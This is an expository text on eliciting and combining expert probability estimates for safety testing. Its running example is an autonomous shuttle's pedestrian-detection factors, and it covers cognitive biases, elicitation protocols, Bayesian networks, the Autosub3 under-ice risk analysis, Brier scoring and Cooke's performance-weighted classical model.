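The head of testing's 0.7 is an anchor, a starting number from which people adjust too little. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed in 1974 that an anchor can sway estimates even when it has nothing to do with the question. They rigged a wheel of fortune to stop at 10 or 65, spun it, and then asked people what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. The median answer was 25 percent among people who saw it stop at 10 and 45 percent among those who saw it stop at 65.

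An expert's first guess can also become an anchor, so the facilitator should ask for bounds before a best estimate: "What is the lowest plausible probability that low sun is active? What is the highest? What is your best guess?" To give a low bound, the engineer has to think of reasons why low sun might be harmless. Hemming and colleagues use the word "plausible" to discourage people from answering 0 and 1. They also advise withholding past data until everyone has given a first estimate, although the experts may look up anything and consult anyone outside the panel. The answer to one question can also anchor the answer to the next. In an example from Rae and Alexander, someone who has just estimated the risk of death per hour of driving will probably give an estimate for motorcycling that is too close to it. Giving each engineer the factors in a different random order would at least stop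 the whole panel from making the same error.

Bounds are usually too narrow. The reef participants gave ranges that the researchers converted to 80 percent intervals, which should contain the true value 80 percent of the time. In the first round, the median man's intervals contained it 61 percent of the time and the median woman's 81 percent. The researchers found no such clear difference by age, affiliation or title. The remedy they used is to let people choose their own level of confidence. When experts estimate a quantity, they give a lowest value, a highest value and a best guess, and then say how sure they are, from 50 to 100 percent, that the truth lies between the bounds. An analyst then stretches or shrinks every range to the same level:

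new lower bound = best − (best − lowest) × (80 ÷ stated confidence)

new upper bound = best + (highest − best) × (80 ÷ stated confidence)

Suppose an engineer thinks low sun multiplies the failure rate by 2, and is 60 percent sure that the true multiplier lies between 1.2 and 4. Her range, standardised to 80 percent confidence, runs from 0.93 to 4.67. A lower bound below 1 means that low sun might slightly reduce failures, and if she doesn't believe that, she can change the bound in the second round. The analyst could have asked for an 80 percent range directly, but Hemming and colleagues cite an earlier study in which experts were less overconfident when they had to state their own confidence first.

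The wording of the evidence matters too. In an experiment that Barbara McNeil and colleagues published in 1982, people chose between surgery and radiation for lung cancer. Eighteen percent chose radiation when outcomes were described as survival figures, such as 90 of 100 patients living through the operation, and 44 percent did when the same outcomes were described as deaths. The wording affected experienced physicians at least as much as patients. Participants were choosing treatments rather than estimating probabilities, but an engineer may well judge the shuttle differently after reading that it "detects 996 pedestrians in 1,000" than after reading that it "misses four". Giving both figures easily counters this kind of framing. Rae and Alexander describe another kind, in which experts pay most attention to whichever part of a problem the briefing covers in most detail. They suggest letting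 experts find relevant information for themselves.

Words such as "likely" mean different things to different people. In 1951 American intelligence analysts wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of the senior officials responsible, later asked the colleagues who had agreed on the phrase what odds they had meant. Their answers ranged from about 20 to 80 percent. Numbers avoid this problem, and frequencies are often clearer than percentages. For example, the question "Of 10,000 pedestrians who step out in low sun, how many will the shuttle fail to detect in time?" makes clear what the engineer is counting.

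Some people still find it hard to turn a feeling into a number. A reference bet can help, using the urn of red and white balls from the earlier definition of a degree of belief. The facilitator asks the engineer whether she would rather win a prize if low sun proves active or if she draws a red ball. With 90 red balls in 100 she prefers the urn, and with 30 she prefers to bet on the sun. The facilitator tries 80, then 40, and closes in from both sides, so that neither end serves as an anchor. If she has no preference at 65, her probability is 0.65. The method assumes that she cares only about the prize. A developer who would lose a bonus if low sun proved active might bet on it as insurance, which would make his number too high.

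### Sharing reasons and revising

After the first estimates, the engineers see everyone's numbers under codenames. The facilitator picks out answers that differ and asks what could make the true value higher or lower. The discussion is partly meant to catch plain mistakes. In a starfish example that Hemming and colleagues give, every expert but one expected at most 0.5 starfish per two-minute survey tow, but the remaining expert's estimate was so high that the group's average was 10.16. After the discussion, three people changed their estimates and the average fell to 0.32, closer to the survey result of 0.14. In the reef trial, one participant had written 60 after confusing starfish with the percentage of coral cover, noticed the mistake, and changed the estimate to 0.6.

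Discussion can also make estimates worse. Rae and Alexander contrast estimating risk with solving riddles, where everyone recognises the right answer once somebody says it. Nobody can recognise the right probability for low sun, so the most confident engineer may win the argument whether or not she is right. They recommend that groups share information as well as estimates, hear minority views and then give people time to reconsider. Each engineer should therefore revise her estimate alone, and if she still believes 0.2 she should keep it, even if everyone else says 0.7.

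The analyst then combines the second-round estimates and sends the result to everyone for sign-off. The written record should include the exact questions, the declared interests, both rounds of estimates and the reasons. Keeping the first round makes it possible to check later whether the discussion brought the estimates closer to the test results. Hemming and colleagues advise at most 15 to 20 questions in a day, so the shuttle's 20 factors would take a full day. In their experience, preparation takes from two weeks to four months.

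### Four protocols compared

The steps above mostly follow IDEA, which stands for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate". Three other protocols arrange the steps differently. Delphi dates from the 1950s and works by post or its modern equivalents. In SHELF, from the University of Sheffield, a group tries to agree on a probability distribution. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission used the third for NUREG-1150, its 1990 study of severe accidents at five nuclear power plants.

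| Protocol | Before the first estimate | Before the final estimate | Final result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi | Experts see only the questions | They see an anonymous summary of the answers, often over several rounds | Average or median of the last round |
| IDEA | Experts have a briefing and do their own research | They see all estimates under codenames and discuss them | Average of private second estimates |
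| SHELF | Experts have training and agree on outer bounds | They see everyone's distributions and discuss them | One distribution that the group agrees on |
| NUREG-1150 | Experts have training, do their own analyses and present them to each other | There is no second round | Average of distributions from private interviews |

Delphi keeps answers anonymous, which limits the influence of the panel's loudest and most senior members. It also has the longest record of trials. A review, *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* (1999), found that Delphi groups did better than a plain average of separate estimates in 12 studies and worse in two, with two ties. They did better than ordinary meetings in five studies and worse in one, also with two ties. The review found no consistent evidence that Delphi beats other structured procedures.

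The drawback of Delphi is that a summary of numbers doesn't show when two experts have read the question differently, so IDEA adds a discussion. In early experiments on Delphi, face-to-face discussion of almanac questions made student groups' estimates less accurate more often than not. But Hemming and colleagues cite later tests in which a single discussion between two private rounds improved accuracy. These findings are compatible if the harm comes from having to settle on an answer in front of others. In the reef trial, the groups' averages almost always did better than individuals, and they improved further after discussion. However, 18 of the 76 participants dropped out before the second round, and no group reconsidered its estimates without discussion, so the trial can't show how much of the improvement came from talking.

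SHELF captures more of the experts' uncertainty because each expert gives a median and quartiles instead of a single number. Its weakness is that a dominant expert can still prevail in the final agreement. To reduce this risk, the facilitator asks what an impartial observer would believe after hearing the whole discussion, so nobody has to give up a personal opinion.

Brito and Dawson (2020), in *Predicting the Validity of Expert Judgments*, describe five experts who used SHELF to assess faults in a robot submarine built for the Arctic. The experts agreed on a probability that each repair would work, and the researchers later compared these probabilities with what happened on 20 further missions by two identical vehicles. Of the 45 faults in their table, 30 had repairs that the experts had given a probability of at least 0.6, and none of those faults came back. Five of the other 15 did. The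 panel therefore ranked the repairs well, but the data are weaker evidence on whether its probabilities were accurate. A fault may not return simply by luck, and two faults never returned even though the panel had given their repairs no chance of working.

Brito and Dawson conclude that the panel's probabilities predict recurrence better when combined with the effort that went into each repair. For example, among the ten repairs that the panel had put at exactly 0.5, the three that failed had taken 1, 1 and 2 units of effort, while the other seven had taken between 4 and 40. However, the panel recorded the effort after the missions, when its members could have known which faults had returned.

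The nuclear procedure guards mainly against snap judgements. The experts had time between meetings to run their own calculations, and they explained their methods to each other before an interviewer took each person's probabilities in private. This procedure costs far more than the other protocols, and nobody can score most of the answers because they concerned accidents that have not happened. The shuttle engineers could borrow one part of the procedure cheaply by giving the optics engineer a week with a lamp and a spare camera before the first round.

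### Importance weights are not probabilities

Many engineering teams already have a different kind of number, importance weights from the Analytic Hierarchy Process, which the mathematician Thomas Saaty developed in the 1970s. People compare factors in pairs and say how many times more important one is than the other, and the method turns their answers into weights that add up to 1. If low sun is twice as important as rain, and rain is twice as important as clothing, the weights are 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7.

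A weight of 0.57 for low sun is its share of the listed factors' total importance, not the probability that it is active. Suppose low sun raises one shuttle's failure rate by 200 percent, rain by 100 percent and a pale coat by 50 percent. For a second shuttle, the figures are 4, 2 and 1 percent. An engineer who judged both perfectly would give them the same weights, although the first shuttle has two active factors and the second has none. The weights also depend on which other factors are listed. If the engineer adds fog and considers it as important as low sun, the weight for low sun falls from 0.57 to 4/11, or 0.36, even though low sun has the same effect as before.

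To get a probability from the weights, the team has to define what "important" measures, test at least one factor and estimate how wrong the comparisons could be. Suppose the engineers define importance as the percentage increase in failures, and a test shows that rain adds 60 percent. Low sun has twice the weight, so it should add 120 percent, which is above the doubling threshold of 100 percent. Suppose also that the team's past comparisons were within a factor of two of the truth about two-thirds of the time. If the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the probability that low sun adds at least 100 percent is about 0.6. This calculation uses the weights only to establish that low sun is twice as bad as rain, which the engineers could have stated directly.

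### Breaking a judgement into parts

Another approach is to divide the question among people who each know part of the answer. The optics engineer might estimate that in low sun, the contrast between pedestrian and street becomes very poor in 20 percent of encounters. The developer might estimate that the software misses 15 pedestrians in 1,000 at very poor contrast and one in 1,000 otherwise. Together, these figures give a failure rate in low sun of:

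0.2 × 0.015 + 0.8 × 0.001 = 0.0038

Rae and Alexander say the evidence on whether such decomposition helps is mixed. It makes the reasoning visible, and errors in the parts may cancel out, but they may also compound. If the 0.2 and the 0.015 are both 50% too high, their product is 2.25 times its correct value. The decomposition can also be wrong, and this one ignores the colour of the coat. Rae and Alexander think decomposition makes sense when experts supply information, but not when the panel needs their understanding of how the causes fit together. The engineers should therefore draw the chain of causes themselves and not just fill in an analyst's version.

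A Bayesian network is a larger version of such a chain. Each condition is a node, arrows run from causes to effects, and each node has a table of its probabilities for every combination of its direct causes. Adee, Gansch and Liggesmeyer (2023), in *Systematic Modeling Approach for Environmental Perception Limitations in Automated Driving*, built one for a car with four lidars on its roof. Two lidar experts supplied the structure of seven nodes. One was whether the system missed an object, and the others were weather, road condition, lighting, reflection, whether something hid the object and whether part of it was cut off from view.

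Adee and colleagues calculated the tables from about 20,000 recorded instances, mostly from highways near Stuttgart, rather than having the experts fill them in. Each entry is the number of misses under a combination of conditions divided by the number of times that combination occurred. Because lidar performs differently at different distances, they divided the area around the car into cells of 20 by 10 metres and gave each cell its own tables. The area they considered has room for 140 cells, so each cell has about 140 instances on average.

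If a combination occurred only three times in a cell, without a miss, its entry is zero. The experts noticed abrupt zeros next to cells with higher miss rates and asked for more data. Adee and colleagues also warn about conditions that are rare but may be critical to safety, such as tunnel lighting. The network correctly predicted whether the system would miss an object about 75 percent of the time, but that figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often the system missed one. If the system missed a quarter of all objects, a network that always predicted a detection would do equally well.

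For a new shuttle with no recordings, experts would have to fill in the tables themselves. Suppose a missed pedestrian has five possible direct causes, each either present or absent: low sun, rain, a dirty lens, a pale coat and a parked vehicle. The table then needs a probability for each combination:

2^5 = 32

The chance of a detection is whatever remains, so it needs no separate entry. Ten causes would need 1,024 entries, which would take an engineer 34 hours at two minutes each. Most of the entries would also describe combinations she has never seen.

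The best-known shortcut is called noisy-OR. The engineer gives a background probability b of a miss when none of the causes is present, and a probability q for each cause that it produces a miss by itself. A formula supplies the rest:

P(miss) = 1 − (1 − b) × (1 − q1) × (1 − q2) × … × (1 − q5)

Noisy-OR takes six numbers instead of 32, but it assumes that each cause acts independently of the others. That assumption fails in the earlier example, where the failure rate was 0.001 in ordinary light whatever the coat, and 0.002 for a dark coat in low sun. From these figures, noisy-OR predicts a rate of 0.002 for a pale coat in low sun, instead of the true rate of 0.010.

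Another shortcut is to add a node between some of the factors and the miss. If low sun, rain and a dirty lens all act by spoiling the picture, the experts can fill in eight entries for "poor picture" and eight more for a miss given the picture, the coat and the parked vehicle, or 16 in total. This assumes that a poor picture has the same effect whatever spoiled it, but glare may hide a pale coat that rain would leave visible.

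Interpolation is even quicker. The engineer gives the rate with no causes present, the rate with all five, and the rate for each cause alone, and a formula calculates the other 25 entries. The rate with all five causes may show that some combination is much worse than its parts, but not which combination. Whichever shortcut the team uses, it should ask directly about any pair that an expert has named as suspicious and replace the calculated entry with the expert's estimate.

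### Losing a vehicle under the ice

In January 2009 the National Oceanography Centre in Southampton planned to send Autosub3, an unmanned submarine, beneath the floating ice of Pine Island Glacier in Antarctica. The centre had lost an earlier vehicle, Autosub2, under another ice shelf in 2005. *Risk Analysis for Autonomous Underwater Vehicle Operations in Extreme Environments* (Brito, Griffiths and Challenor, 2010) describes the centre's process for managing such risks, which relies on expert judgement. *Results of Expert Judgments on the Faults and Risks with Autosub3* (Brito and Griffiths, 2009) reports the experts' judgements and how the centre used them.

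The engineers had good records of the vehicle's faults, but only from missions in open water, all of which it had survived. They couldn't tell from these records how many of the same faults would have been fatal under ice. The centre therefore put that question to eight specialists with between 1.5 and 20 years of experience, none of whom had ever worked for the centre. For each of 63 faults, they gave the probability that it would lead to the loss of the vehicle in open water, in coastal water, under sea ice and under an ice shelf, which made 252 probabilities per specialist. They also recorded their reasons and rated their own confidence from 1 to 5.

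The table shows the average over all 63 faults for the most optimistic and the most pessimistic expert in each environment.

| Environment | Lowest average probability of loss | Highest average probability of loss |
|---|---|---|
| Open water | 0.002 | 0.072 |
| Coastal water | 0.003 | 0.098 |
| Sea ice | 0.017 | 0.282 |
| Ice shelf | 0.071 | 0.393 |

In open water, the highest expert average was 34 times the lowest. Under the ice shelf, it was less than six times the lowest, but the absolute gap was much larger. The most optimistic expert about open water, who had the lowest average there, was among the pessimists about the ice shelf.

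Brito and Griffiths averaged the optimists' and the pessimists' estimates separately for each environment and carried both sets of figures through the analysis, without trying to settle the disagreement. For the ice shelf, both groups gave a very high probability of loss to a line that had come loose and jammed the propulsion motor (0.98 from the optimists and 0.83 from the pessimists). They disagreed about a network failure that had made the vehicle abort its mission and surface. The pessimists rated it the most dangerous fault, at 0.84, but it wasn't in the optimists' top five, so the optimists' figure was at most 0.41.

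To estimate the risk for the whole campaign from these judgements, the researchers used a survival curve, which gives the probability that the vehicle is still intact after a given distance. Each past fault lowers the curve at the distance where it occurred, and faults the experts considered more dangerous lower it more. The centre's director had already set limits on the acceptable risk. The smallest plan had three 60-kilometre missions in open water and three under the ice, with a limit of 0.10. The optimists' figures gave a 0.26 probability of losing the vehicle, and the pessimists' gave 0.56. For a larger plan with three more missions of 120 kilometres, the limit was 0.20 and the estimates were 0.53 and 0.86. Both plans exceeded their limits even on the optimists' figures, so the experts' disagreement made no difference at this point.

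The engineers redesigned a faulty actuator, the motor that moves the steering surfaces, and removed the judgements about faults on that mission from the model. They also decided to run the vehicle for a set distance in safe water, where they could monitor it, before sending it under the ice. The optimists' curve fell by about 0.1 over the first 30 kilometres and by only 0.02 over the next 70, so a vehicle that survived the start was much more likely to survive the rest. By their calculations, monitoring it for 28 kilometres on the smallest plan and 43 on the larger one would meet the director's limits.

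Removing the judgements amounted to assuming that the redesign was certain to work. A later version of the model, which Brito and Dawson describe, multiplies the probability of loss by the probability that the repair fails. The optimists had put the actuator fault at 0.89. If the experts were 90 percent sure of the repair, the fault would still count for:

0.89 × (1 − 0.90) = 0.089

The first three missions under the ice went well. On the fourth, Autosub3 hit the ice 55 kilometres in and came back damaged. The missions had also revealed a ridge about 300 metres high beneath the glacier, and the scientists asked for two more missions to map it. Three of the centre's own experts assessed the new faults and, on average, gave the collision a 0.58 probability of leading to the loss of the vehicle. With these judgements added to the model, the estimated risk was about 5 percent for each extra mission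 and 9 percent for the two together, provided the crew first monitored the vehicle for 48 kilometres. The director approved the missions, and the vehicle completed both.

The second assessment was weaker than the first in one respect, because all three experts worked for the centre that operated the vehicle. The ship was already in Antarctica and the decision couldn't wait for an outside panel, so the centre had little choice. The vehicle's safe return doesn't show the estimate was right, since even if the true risk had been 30 percent instead of 9, the vehicle would still have had a 70 percent chance of returning.

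## Scoring experts and combining their estimates

A test plan usually needs a single probability for each factor, although the submarine's operators kept the optimists' and the pessimists' figures apart. Suppose three of the shuttle's engineers privately estimate the probability that low sun is active as 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9. The team could average the estimates, use the one from the engineer it trusts most, or give more weight to engineers who have judged such questions well before. To choose between these options, it needs a way to score estimates once results come in.

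### The Brier score

The usual score for a yes-or-no question is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which appeared earlier as a way to value a test. Its average over a set of questions is the Brier score, after Glenn Brier, who proposed it for weather forecasts in 1950. Zero is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. If low sun proves active, the outcome is 1 and the engineers score:

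(1 − 0.2)² = 0.64

(1 − 0.5)² = 0.25

(1 − 0.9)² = 0.01

Experts get the best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. An engineer who believes 0.7 and reports 0.7 can expect a score of 0.21. If she reports 0.9 instead, she can expect a worse score of 0.25.

A score means little without a baseline. Someone who always answers 0.5 scores exactly 0.25. If one factor in five is active, someone who always answers 0.2 scores 0.16 on average. An engineer who averages worse than 0.16 over many such factors has been less useful than that constant answer.

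Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, repeat an objection to adding up Brier scores. If an expert says 0.5 for each of 100 coin tosses, the total is the same whether the coin lands heads 50 times or 100 times, so the total doesn't show that the expert misjudged a coin that always landed heads. This is a good reason not to measure calibration by the Brier score alone. The objection matters less when comparing engineers who answered the same questions, because an engineer who said 0.9 for heads each time would score far better on the coin that always landed heads.

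### Why averaging works

The three engineers' scores average 0.30. Their mean estimate is 0.53, which scores 0.22. The mean does better because of an identity that holds for any set of estimates:

average score of the experts = score of their mean + variance of their estimates

0.30 = 0.22 + 0.08

The variance is the average squared distance of the estimates from their mean. It can't be negative, so the mean never does worse than the experts do on average, whatever the outcome. The mean can do worse than the best expert, as it did here against the engineer who said 0.9, who beat it easily. But to rely on that engineer's estimate instead, the team would have had to know in advance which engineer to believe.

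Rae and Alexander attribute the advantage of averaging to "bracketing", which happens when the truth lies between the experts' estimates. Suppose low sun triples the failure rate, and one engineer estimates that it multiplies the rate by 2 and another by 5. Their errors are 1 and 2, but their mean of 3.5 is wrong by only 0.5. The engineers who predicted the height of the embankment also bracketed the truth, so an average would have been more accurate than the typical prediction.

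Estimates can't fall on both sides of the outcome of a single yes-or-no question, because the outcome is always 0 or 1. The three engineers' absolute errors are 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1, which average 0.47, and the error of their mean is also 0.47. On such a question, averaging helps only because squaring the errors penalises one very bad estimate more than several mediocre ones. That seems right for a test plan, since an engineer who gives an active factor a probability of 0.02 may get it dropped.

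Averaging estimates doesn't remove a bias that all the experts share. If all the engineers trust a simulator that renders glare too weakly, their estimates for glare will be too low, and so will the average. Rae and Alexander advise against guessing at a correction, because a team that doesn't know the direction of the bias may make the error much larger.

### Mean, median or odds

An analyst can also pool the estimates by taking their median, which is the middle estimate, or the geometric mean of their odds. The odds are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it isn't. The engineers' odds are 0.25, 1 and 9. Their geometric mean, the cube root of their product, is 1.31, which corresponds to a probability of 1.31 / 2.31 = 0.57.

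| Pooling rule | Pooled estimate | Score if low sun is active | Score if it is not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.53 | 0.22 | 0.28 |
| Median | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.57 | 0.19 | 0.32 |

The best rule for one outcome is the worst for the other, so a team can't choose a rule from a single result. The rules differ more when one expert is very sure. For estimates of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.999, the median is 0.50, the mean is 0.67 and the odds rule gives 0.91. The odds rule treats 0.999 as strong evidence, which is dangerous unless that expert's confidence is based on a measurement. If anyone answers exactly 1, the odds rule gives 1 whatever the others think.

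The rule has to take the geometric mean of the experts' odds rather than their probabilities. Colson and Cooke calculate that the geometric mean of 0.01 and 0.99 is about 0.10. But two experts who give those probabilities that low sun is active also give 0.99 and 0.01 that it isn't, so both possibilities get about 0.10, when they should add up to 1. Using odds gives each a probability of 0.5.

### Pushing the estimate towards 0 or 1

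Pooled estimates are often too close to 0.5. Rae and Alexander cite 2014 work by Jonathan Baron and colleagues, who found that pooled probabilities were more accurate after a formula moved them closer to 0 or 1. One such formula raises the pooled odds to a power greater than 1. For example, a pooled estimate of 0.8 has odds of 4, and squaring them gives odds of 16, or a probability of about 0.94.

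The estimates are too timid for two reasons. A probability can't go below 0 or above 1, so random error in an estimate near either end is more likely to move it towards the middle. Experts also avoid the extremes to allow for their own ignorance. Averaging doesn't cancel these errors, because they tend to be in the same direction.

Pushing the estimate can also make sense when the experts have different evidence. Suppose three engineers all start at 0.2, the share of factors that usually prove active, and each learns something that raises her estimate to 0.4. Her odds have gone from 0.25 to 0.67, so the evidence has multiplied them by 2.67. If one measured the lens, one checked the training images and one replayed old video, and their findings are independent evidence, someone who knew all three would multiply the odds three times:

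0.25 × 2.67³ = 4.7

That is a probability of 0.83, although the three estimates average only 0.4. If all three engineers had watched the same video, there would be only one piece of evidence, and the right answer would be 0.4. An answer of 0.83 would come from counting the video three times.

The usual formula also gets this example wrong. Squaring the odds of 0.4 gives a probability of 0.31, because the formula moves estimates away from 0.5, whereas the evidence moved the engineers away from 0.2. Colleagues at one company also share much of what they know, especially after a discussion round. The shuttle's team should therefore not adjust its pooled estimates unless its own record shows that they are not extreme enough, for example if 90 percent of the factors it put at 0.7 have proved active.

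### Cooke's classical model

A plain average gives every expert the same weight, regardless of their track record. Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, developed the best-known alternative in the late 1980s. His "classical model" weights experts by how well they answer seed questions, whose answers the organisers know and the experts don't.

The model normally uses quantities instead of yes-or-no questions. The shuttle's engineers would estimate how many times higher the failure rate is in low sun. Each would give three numbers: a value she is 95 percent sure the true ratio exceeds (her 5th percentile), a median (her 50th), and a value she is 95 percent sure the ratio is below (her 95th). An analyst turns these into a full distribution, which the team can use to find the probability that low sun at least doubles the failure rate.

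The experts usually answer 10 to 15 seed questions in the same way. For each expert, the analyst counts how many true answers fall into each of the four intervals that the percentiles mark out. In the long run, a perfectly calibrated expert would have 5, 45, 45 and 5 percent of them in the four intervals. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, gives the formula for the mismatch:

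T = 2N × sum of s × ln(s/p)

N is the number of seed questions, s is the observed share in an interval, p is the expected share, and the sum runs over the four intervals. The calibration score is roughly the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would have a mismatch at least this large by chance. For three invented engineers and ten seed questions, it works out like this:

| | Below 5th percentile | 5th to median | Median to 95th | Above 95th percentile | Calibration score |
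|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected | 0.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0.5 | |
| Anna | 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 0.83 |
| Ben | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0.10 |
| Carla | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 0.002 |

The score falls very fast. Carla was surprised six times in ten and Anna twice, but Anna's score is over 400 times as high.

An expert could avoid surprises by giving enormously wide ranges, so the model also has an information score. For each question, the analyst takes the smallest range that contains every expert's percentiles and the true answer, and extends it by 10 percent at each end. The score measures how much more concentrated the expert's distribution is than one spread evenly over that range:

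information = sum of p × ln(p/r)

Here r is the share of the range that each of the expert's four intervals covers. If the range runs from 0 to 10, an engineer who gives 1, 2 and 4 scores 0.88, and one who gives 0.5, 4 and 9 scores 0.03. The analyst averages these scores over the seed questions.

An expert's weight is proportional to their calibration score multiplied by their information score. If Anna, Ben and Carla have information scores of 0.6, 0.9 and 1.5, combining these with their calibration scores gives weights of 84, 15 and less than 1 percent. Carla gave the narrowest ranges but has the smallest weight because her calibration score is much lower than the others'.

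Finally, experts whose calibration score falls below a cut-off get no weight. The analyst tries different cut-offs, scores each resulting pool on the seed questions as if it were another expert, and keeps the cut-off whose pool scores best. With a cut-off above 0.10, only Anna's opinion would count.

The model then averages the experts' distributions, which is different from averaging their percentiles. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) gives the example of two experts whose 90 percent ranges are 0 to 1 and 10 to 11. Averaging the ends of these ranges gives 5 to 6, which both experts consider very unlikely, while averaging the distributions spreads the probability over both original ranges. In one of the paper's cases, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of ground beef had tested positive for salmonella.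 The average of the experts' medians was 533, but the medians of the pooled distributions were close to the true figure of 200.

### How the weights perform on new questions

Early tests of the model gave performance weights a built-in advantage over equal weights, because analysts scored the weights on the same seed questions, and with the same formula, that they had used to set them. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) reports that performance weights beat equal weights in 44 of these first 45 studies.

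A fairer test sets the weights on some seed questions and scores the pool on the others. With ten seed questions, there are 45 ways to choose eight for setting the weights and two for testing, and the analyst averages the scores over all of them. Colson and Cooke did this for 33 studies from 2006 to 2015, and performance weights did better in 26. Cooke and colleagues later extended the set to 49 studies, with 530 experts and 580 seed questions, and performance weights did better in 42. If the two methods were equally good, the chance of performance weights doing better in 42 or more studies would be less than one in five million.

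Earlier tests had been less favourable to performance weights. Colson and Cooke report that Robert Clemen left out one seed question at a time and found that performance weights won in nine of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Cooke objects that this method is biased against performance weights. Suppose one expert gives heads a probability of 0.8 and another gives it 0.2, and a coin has landed heads and tails equally often. The experts deserve equal weight, and their pooled probability of tails is 0.5. If the analyst removes one tail and recalculates the weights from the likelihood of the remaining tosses, the first expert gets four times the weight of the second, and the pooled probability of the missing tail is 0.32. Leaving out a question always shifts weight towards whoever did badly on it. The effect is smaller when many questions remain, but it doesn't vanish, so the objection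 makes the wins that Cooke and colleagues found more convincing.

In the 49 studies, the weighted pool's combined score (calibration times information) was typically 1.6 times that of the equal-weight pool. The whole gain came from narrower distributions, and average calibration was slightly worse, at 0.43 against 0.54 for the equal-weight pool. A team that mainly wants to avoid being surprised by a factor it dropped may not want that trade-off. Cooke, who devised the model, is also an author of both analyses, which compare the pools using the model's own score.

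The benefits of performance weighting look more modest on other measures. Cooke and colleagues compared the errors of single best guesses, although they used the same questions to set the weights and measure the errors. Averages of the experts' medians had errors 1.65 times as large as those of the best performance-weighted pools, and 1.46 times as large as those of equal-weight pools of full distributions. Most of the improvement therefore came from asking for distributions and pooling them properly, which needs no seed questions. *Weighting and aggregating expert ecological judgments* (Hemming, Hanea and colleagues, 2020) applied the model to estimates from the Great Barrier Reef trial. The weights made the pooled distributions more informative but no better calibrated, and with a cut-off, some groups' best guesses were less accurate than those of the median individual.

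The cut-off may be the weakest part of the model. Calleo simulated panels of eight experts with 20 seed questions and measured how well their pooled estimates predicted 40 new quantities, using a standard score for percentiles. Weights without a cut-off reduced the error by 13 to 19 percent compared with equal weights. Weights with the optimised cut-off reduced it little or not at all, because one or two experts received almost all the weight. Real experts may behave differently, but a small team could reasonably use the weights and skip the cut-off.

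Weighting also helps more when panel members differ in reliability. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) applies Cooke's model to panels of language models. Equal averaging was competitive when every language model was strong, but Cooke's weights had a clearer advantage when the panel included unreliable ones.

### Does a good score carry over?

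All these tests compare seed questions with other seed questions. Usually nobody learns the answers to the target questions, the ones the panel was convened to answer, so it is hard to check whether experts who did well on the seed questions will also do well on the target questions. *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model* (Hanea and Nane, 2021) lists the assumption that they will as one of the model's main assumptions.

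Bolger and Rowe (2014), in *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment*, argue that unequal weights are unlikely to bring significant benefits, because it is so difficult to measure an expert's knowledge of the subject reliably and validly. In Rae and Alexander's summary of the argument, seed questions mostly measure skill at describing uncertainty. Someone who knows little about cameras but gives sensibly wide ranges could outscore an optics engineer who is more accurate but overconfident. There is no reason to expect that advantage to carry over to the target question.

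In a reply with the same title, Cooke (2015) complains that Bolger and Rowe ignored the extensive public data on how experts perform. According to Rae and Alexander, he also says that the weights are meant to distinguish experts by calibration, not accuracy, and he sees no reason why calibration wouldn't carry over.

Bolger and Rowe also think that ten seed questions are too few. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) reports their calculation that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration would take 1,546 judgements. This is a strong reason not to draw fine distinctions between similar experts, but experts often differ enormously. About three-quarters of the 530 experts had calibration scores below 0.05, and in Colson and Cooke's 33 studies the best expert's score was typically hundreds of thousands of times the worst expert's. With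 ten questions, we can distinguish Anna from Carla, but perhaps not Anna from Ben.

Cooke and colleagues tested whether such differences are just luck. They shuffled the answers to each seed question among the members of a panel, 1,000 times per study, to create panels of imaginary experts with no consistent ability. The real experts' average calibration score was above the median for the shuffled panels in 42 of the 49 studies, compared with the 24 or so expected by chance. So the differences between experts persist from one seed question to the next. The test can't rule out that some experts were tired all day, or were bad only at the kind of question the organisers had chosen.

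In an early experiment, teachers at a technical training institution scored better than their students on technical questions, which suggests that the scores reflect knowledge of the subject as well as skill with probabilities. But skill at one type of question evidently doesn't guarantee skill at another. Hanea and Nane cite two studies in which experts who were good at giving percentiles for single quantities tended to be worse at judging how quantities depend on each other.

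Bolger and Rowe's doubts seem most serious when the seed questions differ from the target questions and nobody will learn the target answers. But the shuttle team can choose seed questions very similar to the target questions, and it will know within weeks how much low sun matters. It can calculate both the weighted and the unweighted pool before the tests, then see which was closer to the results.

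### Seed questions for the shuttle

Hanea and Nane rank seed questions in two ways. Questions about the subject itself are better than questions about a neighbouring subject, and predictions are better than questions about past results. The ideal seed question for the shuttle would therefore concern an effect that the team is about to measure on the current version, such as the first few factors in next week's simulations. If the team can't wait for those results, effects it has already measured on an earlier version are the next best choice:

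"On last year's software, how many times higher was the rate of missed pedestrians in rain of 5 millimetres an hour than in dry weather? Give your 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles."

This has the same form as the question about low sun, and Hanea and Nane consider that similarity essential. General-knowledge questions about cameras or road accidents would be a much poorer test. So would questions about the brightness of the sun, which an optics engineer could answer well without knowing how the software reacts to it.

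A new shuttle may have no earlier version. Hanea and Nane describe a similar problem with a parasite new to a species of oyster. The organisers asked about the same parasite in another oyster species, and about another parasite in the same species. The shuttle's team could likewise ask about the same camera with different software, and the same software with a different camera.

The questions should include factors that turned out to be harmless. Otherwise an engineer who thinks everything matters will score undeservedly well. Nobody who saw the old results can answer, which may exclude some of the most experienced engineers. Hemming and colleagues recommend that at least two people who know the subject review the questions, and Hanea and Nane point out that these reviewers can't serve on the panel.

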